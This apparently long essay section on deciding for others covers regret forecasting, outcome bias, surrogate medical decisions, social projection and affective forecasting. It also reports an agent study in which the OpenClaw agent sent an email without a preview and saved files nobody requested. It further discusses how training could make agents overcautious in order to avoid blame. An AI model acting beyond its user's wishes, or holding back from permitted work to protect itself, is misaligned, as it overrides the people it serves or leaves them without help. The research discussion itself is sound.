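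These overestimates fit the impact bias, the tendency to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect feelings. But the losing students had also received a small consolation prize, which may have reduced their regret. Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008), in *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, repeated the pricing game without the prize. Some students played for $10 and lost, while others only imagined losing. They marked their regret on a line 225 millimetres long. Students who lost narrowly averaged 146, while those who imagined a narrow loss averaged 104. For wide losses, the two groups were about the same, at 66 and 69.

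So the error reversed, though the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. A computer told the narrow losers that their rejected arrangement had been right, but the researchers excluded 12 of those 30 students because they didn't believe some part of the set-up. These 12 had reported much less regret, about 95, and including them would lower the narrow losers' average to roughly 125. On the other hand, another group forecast their regret while playing as real contestants and predicted only 87, so the low forecasts probably weren't just due to people not taking an imaginary game seriously.

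After the pricing game, the students earned a dollar for each card they turned over, knowing that one card in the pack would wipe out their winnings. Once they had turned over as many as they had planned to, they could stop or risk one more. Among the students who believed the set-up, 78% of those who had actually had a narrow loss chose to stop, compared with 33% of those who had only imagined one. Each group had fewer than twenty people, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but if the effect is real, one painful near miss can make a principal more cautious about an unrelated choice.

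In two experiments in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, people who unexpectedly failed in a negotiation felt less regret than they had predicted, while students who got better marks than they expected felt slightly more. An agent therefore can't apply a single correction to a principal's forecast of her own regret. It would have to consider, among other things, whether anything will soften the loss. All of these participants were also predicting their own feelings, whereas an assistant predicting the traveller's feelings has to guess at her temperament as well.

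### Luck in the verdict

Even if the assistant forecasts her feelings perfectly, her judgement of its decision may still depend on what the airline did afterwards. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as better or worse because of how it turned out, even when the person judging knows everything the decision-maker knew.

Results are often useful evidence of how well someone decides. If a stranger's investments keep failing, he probably chooses badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave their participants the probabilities, so that they no longer had this reason to judge a decision by its result. In one case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. Twenty students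 rated the thinking behind this decision from −3, for incorrect and inexcusable, to 3, for clearly correct. Their average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Each student saw both versions, separated by other cases. Many remembered and repeated their earlier answers, which probably made the effect look smaller. Of the last eight students, seven said afterwards that the outcome should not count, but all seven showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successes higher. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in a preregistered study of 692 people and again found that outcomes changed the ratings.

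The bias was larger when the physician had made the decision (0.80 points) than when the patient had made it himself (0.48). This difference was only just statistically significant, and it mostly disappeared in a second experiment with 41 students. This is weak evidence that people judge bad luck more harshly when a delegate made the decision than when the person affected made it.

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to the traveller's position, because the participants learned what the rejected option would have brought. A man can take $200 or accept an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost but 9.3 when it would have won, though he received $200 either way. The traveller may judge her assistant similarly.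 If it waits and she gets home on the original flight, she may well call it shrewd, even though waiting leaves her stranded nine times out of ten.

An agent should therefore treat later approval as evidence of both its judgement and its luck. A complaint at breakfast about the $600 partly reflects the assistant's judgement and partly the airline's crew rota. The luck would average out over hundreds of similar purchases, but after a single purchase the assistant can't separate it from judgement unless it has a record of what it knew at three o'clock.

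### Blame, and the safe choice

An agent that expects principals to judge by results has a reason to protect itself. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing gambles for both of them, in which each of them would win $20 or nothing. The students stated how much they would pay, or need to be paid, to let the classmate make two more choices. Then they read what the classmate had chosen and how the gambles had turned out, and answered again.

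After two wins, 18 students became more willing to leave the choice to the classmate and one became less willing. After two losses, five became more willing and 20 less. The rest, a little over half, did not change. In one version, the bias led students to trust a classmate who won more than one who lost, even though the loser had made the better decision. The classmate first drew from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, where red won, and then switched to an ordinary deck. Drawing a black card suggests that the unknown deck holds more black cards, so the classmate who lost had better grounds for switching.

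The experiment measured principals' reactions, which give agents a motive for caution, but it did not test whether agents who anticipate those reactions act more cautiously. Outcome bias alone also does not explain why an agent would prefer to do nothing, since doing nothing can turn out badly too. That preference also depends on people feeling more responsible for an action that goes wrong than for a missed opportunity, and expecting more regret when a bad result follows an unusual choice than when it follows a routine one. If the assistant waits and the traveller is stranded, she will probably blame the airline, whereas she is more likely to blame the assistant if it charges an unnecessary ticket to her card.

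Whether the assistant buys the ticket depends on how much more blame it expects for acting than for waiting. Suppose it wants only to minimise expected blame, and that leaving someone stranded by waiting would bring it one unit. If the chance of a wasted ticket is one in ten and the chance of being stranded is nine in ten, the assistant will buy unless a wasted ticket would bring more than nine units, so only an extremely timid assistant would wait. At even odds, any extra blame for acting would stop it from buying.

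The safe choice isn't always inaction. In another case from Baron and Hershey, a woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed not to treat it immediately unless the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would therefore raise the probability only to

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%,

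which is still below the threshold, so the test has risks and costs but no use. Students nonetheless rated the physician who ordered it between 11 and 17, depending on the outcome, and the physician who didn't between −9 and −1. A physician worried about blame would order the X-ray. Ordinary expectations settle which choice is safe, and in medicine they often favour doing something.

Training could produce similar caution in an AI agent, even though it has no career to protect. If the people who rate its work see the results and mark down a wasted ticket more heavily than a missed flight, the scores will favour waiting more often than travellers would want. Some of that caution might be appropriate, because a rater who objects to the wasted ticket may also be objecting that the assistant spent money without permission.

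### Twenty students and an email

The OpenClaw experiment by Pochampally and colleagues is an attempt to observe that last complaint directly. The 20 students, all undergraduates at Virginia Tech, had used ChatGPT but had little experience of software that acts for them. Each spent 25 to 30 minutes on the tasks with the agent, which could read and write files and send messages from a test email account. The documents were invented. After each of five tasks, the students answered seven questions on scales from 1 to 5 and wrote down what had seemed most confusing or risky. The averages for four of the questions were:

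| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Find the final version of an assignment and check for missing materials | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

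The email's ratings of 3.70 for success and 4.65 for wanting the agent to ask first measure different things, so it is more informative to compare tasks on the same question. The students wanted the agent to ask first more for the email than for the other tasks, and that difference is unlikely to be chance even with 20 people. Their wish to check the result did not differ reliably between tasks. This fits the researchers' view that the students cared more about having the final say than about errors, although so small a study could easily miss a moderate difference in the wish to check.

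The written answers are consistent with this. All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One thought it risky to let the agent send the message unchecked, but said that "it did a good job with the information provided". Pochampally and colleagues classed the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, since a mistake could lead a student to hand in the wrong version of graded work. But the agent only named the file, which the student could look at before submitting, whereas an email goes to another person and can't be taken back. The researchers suggest that these two features of the email matter more than the stakes, but acknowledge that the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure which difference counts.

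The researchers did not ask about regret in any of their seven questions or use the Decision Regret Scale, a short questionnaire from medical research. They inferred delegation regret from written answers that combined praise for the work with discomfort that the agent had acted. Since they had asked what was most confusing or risky, they were bound to collect worries, and someone can worry about what could have gone wrong without wishing that the agent had held back. Participants also answered within minutes, and no professor read the email, so nobody had a reply to be pleased or embarrassed about. The study therefore cannot show whether the discomfort would last after a helpful reply.

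The students always did the email task second, so their reaction may partly have been surprise at the first action that reached beyond the computer. This version of OpenClaw also sends messages without showing them to the user first, so a different agent might have drawn no complaints. Pochampally and colleagues argue that real stakes would have made the objections stronger, and that computer scientists are probably more relaxed about such software than other people. Both guesses are reasonable, but a student in a hurry for a real answer might also have cared less about seeing the email first.

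A harder problem is that the students may have authorised what the agent did. Pochampally and colleagues describe delegation regret as a response to an agent that goes beyond what the user would have authorised. But the task was to write and send an email, and one student admitted giving that instruction. A person told to email a professor would seem to pass the American Law Institute's test of reasonable belief easily.

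One can reply that the student approved sending an email before it was written, and so did not approve its contents. The student gave roughly this reason, saying that they might have wanted to add or leave out some context. A human assistant writing to a professor in a student's name would probably show the student a draft, and an instruction to send it can imply that expectation. If nearly everyone wants a preview, an agent that knows this can hardly claim to believe that a particular user doesn't. Still, OpenClaw had no such evidence about these students, and its literal reading of the request was at least defensible. The students were also following a scenario that the researchers had written, so it is unclear how far "send it" expressed their own wishes.

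OpenClaw exceeded its instructions more clearly in the schedule task. It saved the schedule as a file that the students had not requested, sometimes without mentioning it, and eight of the 20 wrote that this had surprised them. Yet their average wish for it to ask first was only 2.55 on that task. They minded the unrequested file much less than the email, which their instructions had appeared to request. Their wish to be consulted seems to have depended more on whether they could undo the action and whether it reached someone else than on whether they had allowed it. An agent that predicted only whether it had permission could reasonably have sent the email, but the students would still have wished it had shown them the draft.

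## How well surrogates predict patients, and how far they project their own wishes

The OpenClaw agent had almost no information about the students it was writing for. A medical surrogate usually knows far more about the patient. She may have been married to him for forty years, nursed him through other illnesses, and heard what he thought of the way his own parents died. She should be among the people best able to predict what he would want.

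### Asking both of them

Once a patient can't make decisions, researchers can't check his surrogate's choice against his own. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe the usual alternative. Researchers ask a patient who is still competent which treatments he would want in a hypothetical case where he isn't. They separately ask his surrogate to predict his answers, then count how often the two agree. In one case, the patient imagines that a major stroke has left him in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine, and that after a few months his doctor thinks he is unlikely to wake. He has to say whether the doctor should try to revive him if his heart stops.

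*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by Shalowitz and colleagues, had already combined 16 such studies, covering 151 cases and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Surrogates predicted 68% of the patients' answers correctly, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time. Surrogates whom the patients had picked did no better than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. In several studies, physicians did worse than either.

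A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), lists studies with a median agreement of 71%. The middle half of the results lie between 64% and 75%. The median is not a pooled estimate, and the studies differ greatly in size, but it gives little reason to revise the older figure.

Surrogates' accuracy varies widely with the illness in question. In one study listed by Clayton and colleagues, with 235 patient-surrogate pairs, surrogates were right 71% of the time about severe dementia and 36% about a stroke. In another, with 60 pairs, their accuracy averaged 51% for the patient's current health and 30% for cancer. Accuracy below 50% can still be better than guessing if the questionnaire offers more than two answers.

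Differences between surrogates are smaller and harder to explain. Wives were slightly more accurate than husbands, at 74% against 69%. In a study of 300 pairs, surrogates with personal experience of life-sustaining treatment had less than half the odds of predicting correctly compared with those without it. They may have relied on that experience instead of what they knew of the patient, but the study cannot show this.

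Surrogates can also score well just because most patients want the same treatment. A later study, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surveyed 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about stroke treatments. For a drug that dissolves blood clots, surrogates were right 96% of the time, but only five of the 200 patients would have refused it, and the surrogates identified just one of them.

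### Whether talking about it helps

Surrogates may predict better if patients tell them what they want. In the study of 300 pairs, surrogates who had discussed end-of-life care in detail with the patient had 1.89 times the odds of predicting correctly, which would raise a 60% chance to about 74%. But pairs who have these discussions may also be closer or more alike in other ways, so the discussions may not be the cause.

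In *Advance directives as acts of communication*, Ditto and colleagues (2001) used a randomised trial to test whether advance directives help surrogates predict patients' wishes. They recruited 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates these patients had chosen, mostly husbands, wives and children. The surrogates predicted the patients' wishes about four treatments in nine illnesses. One group of surrogates had no help. The others first read a directive the patient had filled in, which either set out choices for particular medical situations or described the patient's values more generally. Half of those who read a directive also discussed it with the patient.

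None of this made the surrogates significantly more accurate for any illness or treatment. But when the patient had never written a directive before, discussing it made both people more comfortable and made them feel that the surrogate understood the patient better. Clayton and colleagues include a survey of 2,750 couples with a similar result. When patients had discussed their wishes with someone, surrogates were less likely to be unsure of the answer but no less likely to be wrong.

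Some later trials are more encouraging. *Effectiveness of an Advance Care Planning Intervention in Adults Receiving Dialysis* tested structured planning sessions, led by health workers at dialysis centres, in a trial of 426 pairs of patients and surrogates. Afterwards, pairs in the planning group agreed about the goals of end-of-life care more often than pairs who had received usual care. *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital* tested planning with trained staff in a Swiss trial of 115 patients. Six months later, the surrogate or the physician knew the patient's wishes in 62% of cases in the planning group, compared with 30% in the control group. The Swiss results count physicians as well as surrogates, and staff had also written down more of the patients' wishes about resuscitation. More patients in the planning group died or received their last care where they had wanted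 to, but their other wishes were no more likely to be fulfilled.

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Ditto and colleagues. A conversation can probably convey one broad goal, such as staying comfortable rather than living as long as possible, but the surrogates in Ditto's trial had to apply what they had heard to 36 combinations of illness and treatment, many of which the patient may never have considered. *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, another randomised trial, was inconclusive. Agreement held steady or rose on all 12 questions after the discussion and fell on half of them in the control group, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

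Watching a video may help surrogates predict better than hearing a description does. In one experiment, every surrogate who had watched a film of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. If the effect is real, surrogates err partly because they and the patients imagine different illnesses from the same description. But the experiment had only 14 pairs, so a few different answers would have changed the result completely.

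### Patients who change their minds

A surrogate may remember exactly what a patient said, but the patient may have changed their mind since. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found 24 studies that had asked people about their wishes more than once and reported enough data to measure change. In 17 of them, more than 70% of the preferences were stable. Seriously ill patients changed their answers less than older people in reasonable health. Wishes to refuse a treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive one, so a surrogate can rely somewhat more on an old refusal than on an old request.

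Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, came to a gloomier conclusion from 25 newer studies. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. The two reviews are easier to reconcile than they look, because Murali and colleagues counted anyone who changed even once, and many of their studies asked more than twice. Suppose that at each new interview a patient has a 20% chance of giving a different answer from last time. With two interviews, 20% of patients will have changed. With five, the share who have changed at least once will be

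1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59%,

although the patients are no more fickle than before. Among the better studies in the review, each additional interview was associated with about seven percentage points more patients changing. Where a study reported several figures for change, the reviewers also took the highest.

Some of the change is systematic, since patients were more likely to revise their wishes when they misunderstood their prognosis, felt hopeless, or had recently been in hospital. Some of these revisions come from learning more, and others from a temporary low in health or mood. The reviewers mention one study that asked dying patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and mood. A surrogate asked to choose what such a patient "would have chosen" has to decide which of his recent wishes to follow, and the rule of substituted judgement gives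 little help. The instability also limits how accurate any predictor could be.

### What a match leaves out

Suppose a man says he would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke, and his wife correctly predicts his answer. The researchers would count her prediction as a success. Years later he has the stroke, she refuses the ventilator for him, and he dies. She has probably done what substituted judgement requires, but she has not predicted his later approval, because he never gave a verdict on her decision.

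Suppose the ambulance crew put him on a ventilator before she arrived, and he recovered enough to talk. He might be furious, or he might be glad to be alive and surprised by how much he still enjoys. We can't tell which from his answer to the questionnaire, because he gave it when he was well, about a condition he had never experienced, and his opinion now would also depend on how far he had recovered. Many psychiatric patients who had not thought they needed to be in hospital later said that they had. A surrogate could therefore predict a refusal correctly but be wrong about what the patient would eventually think of it, or predict his answer wrongly and choose a treatment that he came to endorse.

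The experiments also leave out the pressures of deciding in a hospital. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, where they have to absorb medical facts while grieving and short of time. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) compares this whole line of research to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television quiz in which couples guessed each other's answers. It argues that by counting how often surrogates "get it right", researchers have neglected how surrogates make decisions. The criticism is fair, since a surrogate may know what the patient would say and decide on something else. But the research is still useful for an agent trying to work out what its principal wants, because it shows how often people misjudge even the stated wishes of someone they know well.

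### The surrogate's own wishes

One likely source of these mistakes is social projection, which means using one's own preferences to predict another person's. For example, a wife who would hate to live on a feeding tube might assume her husband would too.

Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments*, looked for projection in 60 pairs of college students and parents, and then in 361 older outpatients and their surrogates. The surrogates predicted the other person's wishes and stated their own for the same cases. Their predictions were closer to their own wishes than to the other person's. When they were wrong, they had usually predicted what they themselves would want. Yet surrogates who predicted their own preference were right more often than those who predicted the opposite.

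Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at seriously ill hospital patients whose surrogates had predicted their wishes wrongly. They checked whether each wrong prediction matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient. Of the 144 surrogates who were wrong about whether the patient wanted resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. Of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would rather extend his life or relieve his pain, 88.4% had done so.

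Neither figure shows how much harm projection does. If surrogates' wishes were evenly split and had nothing to do with their predictions, half of their mistakes would still match their own wishes. More importantly, looking only at mistakes leaves out the cases where projection led to a correct prediction. Suppose 100 surrogates always predict their own wish, and 70 of them want what the patient wants. All 30 mistakes would match the surrogates' own wishes, but projection would also have produced the 70 correct predictions. The influence could also run in the other direction, since a surrogate who believes that her husband wants to be left in peace may come to want this for him.

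A surrogate may also want something different for the patient than she would want for herself in the patient's place. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in Britain to imagine a fatal illness and a burdensome treatment that would either restore the patient's health or leave the patient bedbound or unaware. At each chance of recovery, from 90% down to 10%, participants chose whether to accept the treatment for themselves, chose on behalf of their partner, and predicted what their partner would choose.

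On average, participants predicted almost the same choices for their partners as they made for themselves. But when they decided for a partner, they chose more treatment, accepting it at odds of recovery about seven points lower than they would have accepted for themselves and about five points lower than they predicted the partner would accept. Participants who had discussed the subject beforehand were more confident, but their decisions were no closer to their predictions. The partners did not take part, so the study could not measure how accurate the predictions were. Still, someone who saw only the final decisions would have mistaken some deliberate departures from the partner's wishes for prediction errors.

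Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Surrogates Make Treatment Decisions for Patients with Dementia?*, show how far people will depart even from written wishes. They gave 1,445 American adults three cases each about an 85-year-old who was unconscious after a sudden illness such as a heart attack. Respondents said whether the patient's spouse should choose treatment to extend life or care to keep the patient comfortable. The researchers varied whether the patient had dementia, was permanently bedridden, or both, and whether he or she had left a directive. Where there was a directive, these were the shares of respondents who followed it:

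| Patient | Directive asked for comfort care | Directive asked for life-extending treatment |
|---|---|---|
| With dementia | 90.8% | 72.5% |
| Bedridden, without dementia | 76.9% | 92.2% |

Respondents overruled patients in both directions. More than a quarter refused life-extending treatment for patients with dementia who had asked for it, and nearly a quarter imposed it on bedridden patients who had asked for comfort. Respondents had just read what the patient wanted and were asked what the spouse *should* choose, so these weren't errors of prediction. Many evidently thought that the patient's quality of life mattered as well as the patient's wishes. In a sample of their written comments, 39% mentioned quality of life, the same share mentioned honouring the patient's wishes, and 23% mentioned what they would want for themselves.

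When the patient's wishes were unclear, respondents were more likely to choose what they would want for themselves. But projection can't be the whole explanation. Only 27% said they would want invasive treatment if it left them unable to live independently, yet more than 70% recommended life-extending treatment for a bedridden patient without dementia who had left no directive. People seem more willing to let themselves die than to let someone else die. The two questions differ in wording, but the gap is large and fits what Batteux and colleagues found.

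### Dawes's defence of projection

Psychologists have long treated projection as an error. They speak of a false consensus effect when people who hold a view think it more common than people who reject it do. Robyn Dawes objected that good reasoning should produce this difference. If most people in a group want something, any one member probably wants it. Dawes (1999) points out that correlation is symmetric, so the inference also works in reverse, and one member's wish is evidence about the group, even when that member is oneself.

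The argument has a simple mathematical form. Let *p* be the share of people who would want a certain treatment, and suppose that a surrogate has no idea what *p* is, so she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. She then notices that she would want the treatment herself. If she is a typical draw from the population, the probability of this was *p*, so she should now give each value of *p* a weight proportional to *p*. The probability that another person also wants the treatment is the average of *p* under these new weights:

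∫ *p* · *p* d*p* / ∫ *p* d*p* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Someone who would refuse the treatment should, by the same reasoning, think that only a third of people would want it. The two estimates are far apart, but neither person has made a mistake. (That surrogates are right about 68% of the time is a coincidence, since their accuracy depends on the cases and on what they know about the patient.)

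An article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a group of college students, 30% of whom believed that technologically advanced aliens exist. The believers thought that about 60% of their peers agreed with them. That was about twice the actual share, but slightly less than Dawes's argument would allow someone whose only evidence was their own belief.

Most people do have other evidence, so their own opinion should count for much less. With a uniform prior, if *k* out of *n* people want something, the probability that the next person will want it is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose one of the believers has asked ten friends about aliens and three agreed with her. Counting herself, four of the 11 people are believers, so her estimate should be 5/13, or about 38%. Without her own view, it would have been 4/12, or about 33%. If she still says 60%, she is giving her own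 opinion far more weight than anyone else's, which Dawes's argument doesn't justify.

Projection can therefore be reasonable and still be a poor way of predicting. Suppose that 70% of people want a treatment and that surrogates, paired with patients at random, always predict their own wish. Those who want the treatment will be right 70% of the time and those who don't will be right 30% of the time. Overall accuracy will be

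0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%.

This is more accurate than a coin toss, but predicting "yes" for everyone would be right 70% of the time. Projection is more accurate when the surrogate is similar to the patient in relevant ways. If couples agree about a treatment 80% of the time, a wife who gives her own answer will be right 80% of the time, whatever the rest of the population thinks.

But a relative's position differs from the patient's, which can push all her errors in the same direction. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 88% of patients but only 65% of family members considered independence in everyday activities important. Prolonging life mattered to 37% of patients and 52% of family members. Relatives who projected these priorities would too often choose a longer life over an independent one. A surrogate who knows about this tendency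 can partly correct for it. She also has evidence about her husband that Dawes's calculation leaves out. If he once told her clearly that he never wanted a feeding tube, that should outweigh what she would want in his place.

### Whether language models project

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Mixtral for the false consensus effect. They used four stories from the original 1977 psychology experiments. In one, a professor lets a class vote on whether to write term papers individually or in groups of three. The researchers told the model that it was an undergraduate who had chosen one of the options, and asked what percentage of people would agree. They used 40 such characters, half of them European American and half Korean.

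Claude 3 Opus estimated support for individual papers at 60% when its character had chosen them and 40% when its character had chosen group work. GPT-4's estimates for this story were nearly the same, 60.0% and 59.7%. Each model showed the effect in three of the four stories, usually less strongly than people do. Prompts that made the model reason repeatedly reduced it. Developers have long since replaced all four models, so the figures are now of historical interest, but the question behind the design also applies to newer models.

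The researchers assigned the choices because the models' own choices hardly varied. The experiment therefore mostly measured how a model responds to being told what one student chose, rather than how it projects its own preference. One student's choice is evidence about other students' choices. Under Dawes's assumptions, the estimate should be 67% after one choice and 33% after the other, a larger gap than Claude's. Choi and colleagues say they also found the effect where a model's free choices did vary, which is closer to human projection.

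A more direct test would copy Fagerlin and colleagues' test of surrogates. Researchers would record what a model recommends when it has no information about the principal, then give it information about a real person and ask it to predict that person's choice. Errors that tended towards its earlier recommendation would be a form of projection. Fulay and colleagues came close to this when they compared models' votes for imaginary Americans with the models' default votes, but they could not count errors because imaginary voters have no opinions of their own.

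If models do project, Dawes's defence doesn't apply to them. His calculation assumes that the predictor is drawn from the same population as the person she is predicting, so that she wants the treatment with probability *p*. A model's default answer comes from its training data, the raters who scored its outputs, and its developer's decisions. When Choi and colleagues let the models choose freely in a story about whether to sign a document, GPT-4 signed for all 40 characters, while Claude 3 Opus refused for all 40. Two groups of 40 students drawn from one population would almost never differ this much, but 40 answers from one model are closer to one answer repeated 40 times than to the separate answers of 40 people.

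How much we can learn from a model's default answer depends on how the model came to give it. If a model would recommend a treatment whatever share *p* of people wanted it, its recommendation carries no information about *p*, and someone who started with a uniform prior should still put the chance that a given patient wants the treatment at one half. If training has instead made the model reliably give the majority's answer, a recommendation means that *p* is above one half, and the chance rises to three quarters. Such a model would be a better guide than a single human's own wishes, which justified an estimate of only two thirds.

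Real models presumably lie somewhere between these extremes, and in different places for different questions. Only comparing their answers with real people's can show where. Until someone does that, an assistant that is reluctant to spend money by default has no reason to think that the sleeping traveller is reluctant too. The traveller's mother would have at least some reason to think that the traveller shares her own attitude to spending $600.

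### What deciding costs the surrogate

Making decisions for someone else can also distress human surrogates. In *Systematic Review*, Wendler and Rid (2011) collected 40 studies covering 2,854 people who had made treatment decisions for others. In the studies that measured emotional harm, at least a third of the surrogates suffered it as a result of deciding, typically for months and sometimes for years. They most often described stress, guilt about their decisions, and doubt about whether they had decided correctly. In nine of the studies, a few surrogates also reported benefits, such as satisfaction at having supported the patient. Some of the distress was probably grief, which the studies could not always separate from the effect of deciding.

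Surrogates often said that knowing what the patient wanted made the decision easier to bear, so the comfort that Ditto and colleagues observed was a real benefit, even though surrogates' accuracy did not improve. But a surrogate who wrongly believes that she knows her husband's wishes may feel better and have less reason to look for evidence that she is mistaken. In the dialysis trial, where planning did improve agreement about goals, bereaved surrogates were less anxious than those in the control group, but no less depressed.

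Patients care about who decides for them as well as what that person chooses. Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, asked 618 people online and 50 older people how a vital treatment decision should be made for an incapacitated patient, imagining themselves as the patient or as a relative. Both groups preferred a surrogate whom the patient had chosen. The online group ranked a family discussion second and a family vote third, ahead of the physician, a relative appointed by law, or a statistical rule. In a second study, with 64 families, the chosen surrogate, the legally appointed one and the family as a group were about equally accurate. People may prefer a chosen surrogate because they wrongly believe that person knows them best, or because they value the choice for its own sake.

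Patients also differ in how strictly they want a surrogate to follow their wishes. Sehgal and colleagues (1992), in *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to continue dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. They then asked how much leeway a surrogate and physician should have to override that answer if doing so would be in the patient's best interests. Thirty-nine per cent would allow none and 31% would allow complete leeway, with the rest in between. A surrogate therefore can't tell from a patient's views on dialysis alone whether he would want her to override them for his own good.

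## Overestimating how strongly the principal will react

If a dialysis patient lets his surrogate override his wishes for his own good, she has to predict what he would choose and also judge what his life on dialysis would be like, which depends partly on how he would feel about it. Her guess about his feelings is an affective forecast, and so is the assistant's guess about how the traveller would feel if it wasted $600.

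People usually know whether an event will please or upset them. Their main error is to expect a stronger or longer-lasting reaction than they will have. This error, called the impact bias, also appears in some forecasts of regret. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) give the example of a buyer who overestimates how much pleasure a new car will bring her and might do better to spend the money on something else. An agent that bought the car for her based on the same forecast would make the same mistake.

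### A job rejection and a football game

One cause of the bias is that people don't foresee how well they will cope. In *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) had 91 women at the University of Texas apply for a job that paid $25. Each woman answered interview questions and then received a rejection letter. Half believed that one business student was deciding, based on questions that had little to do with the job. The others believed that the questions were relevant, that three students were deciding, and that all three had to agree to reject an applicant. Some of the women predicted beforehand how happy they would feel after a rejection. The table gives their average change in happiness since arriving, on a ten-point scale.

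| Who decided | Predicted, at once | Actual, at once | Predicted, after ten minutes | Actual, after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One poorly informed student | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| Three well-informed students | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |

The women expected both kinds of rejection to hurt equally. Ten minutes after being rejected, those who had faced a single judge were as happy as when they arrived, while the others still felt worse. Gilbert and colleagues think people soften bad news by explaining it away, which is easier when the judge knew almost nothing about them, but don't anticipate this. Each group had only about 20 women, and one statistical test of the full pattern fell short of significance, but overall the women greatly overestimated how bad they would feel.

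Wilson and Gilbert add that people who recover unexpectedly well tend to credit someone or something else. A principal who gets over a setback quickly may therefore thank an assistant that did nothing to help.

Gilbert and colleagues also studied more serious events. Students who had never been through a break-up predicted that their happiness would average 3.89 out of 7 two months after one, while students whose relationship had ended within the past two months averaged 5.42. The two groups were different people, though, and some in the second group had probably ended the relationship themselves. Junior professors expected to average 3.42 in the first five years after a university denied them tenure, a permanent post. Those who had gone through this averaged 4.71, but there were only seven of them.

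The other main cause is focalism, thinking too much about the event and too little about everything else that will be going on. In *Focalism*, Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000) asked 27 football fans at the University of Virginia how happy they would be on the days after a game two months away. Some first filled in a diary page for a day that week, estimating how long they would spend in class, studying, eating and seeing friends. Virginia won. On a nine-point scale, fans who had not filled in the diary had expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual the next day, but were 0.14 points less happy than usual. Those who had filled it in had expected to be only 0.08 points happier, and were 0.54 points less happy.

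The diary made the forecasts more modest, though with so few fans the gain in accuracy was not quite statistically significant. In a separate study, fans listed what they had been thinking about on the Monday or Tuesday after a game. Only three of their 283 answers mentioned the game. An assistant predicting how the traveller will feel about the $600 later in the week could try something like the diary, using her calendar to see what else may occupy her by then, such as a presentation or a child's birthday.

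### When present tastes distort the forecast

Projection bias is assuming that future tastes will resemble present ones more than they will. Unlike social projection, it can occur when someone is predicting only for herself. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express it as a formula. Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the satisfaction someone gets from *c* when she is in state *s*, for example from a sandwich when she is hungry. If she is now in state *s*′, she predicts that her satisfaction will be

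*ũ*(*c*, *s* | *s*′) = (1 − α) *u*(*c*, *s*) + α *u*(*c*, *s*′).

If α is 0, she predicts correctly. If α is 1, she expects to feel about the sandwich as she does now. For values in between, she sees which way her tastes will change but underestimates how much.

Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Among those who were hungry and would be hungry again when the snack came, 78% chose something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar. Among those who had just eaten and would receive the snack just after eating, 26% did. Among hungry workers who would receive the snack after lunch, 42% did, because they allowed for being less hungry, but not by enough.

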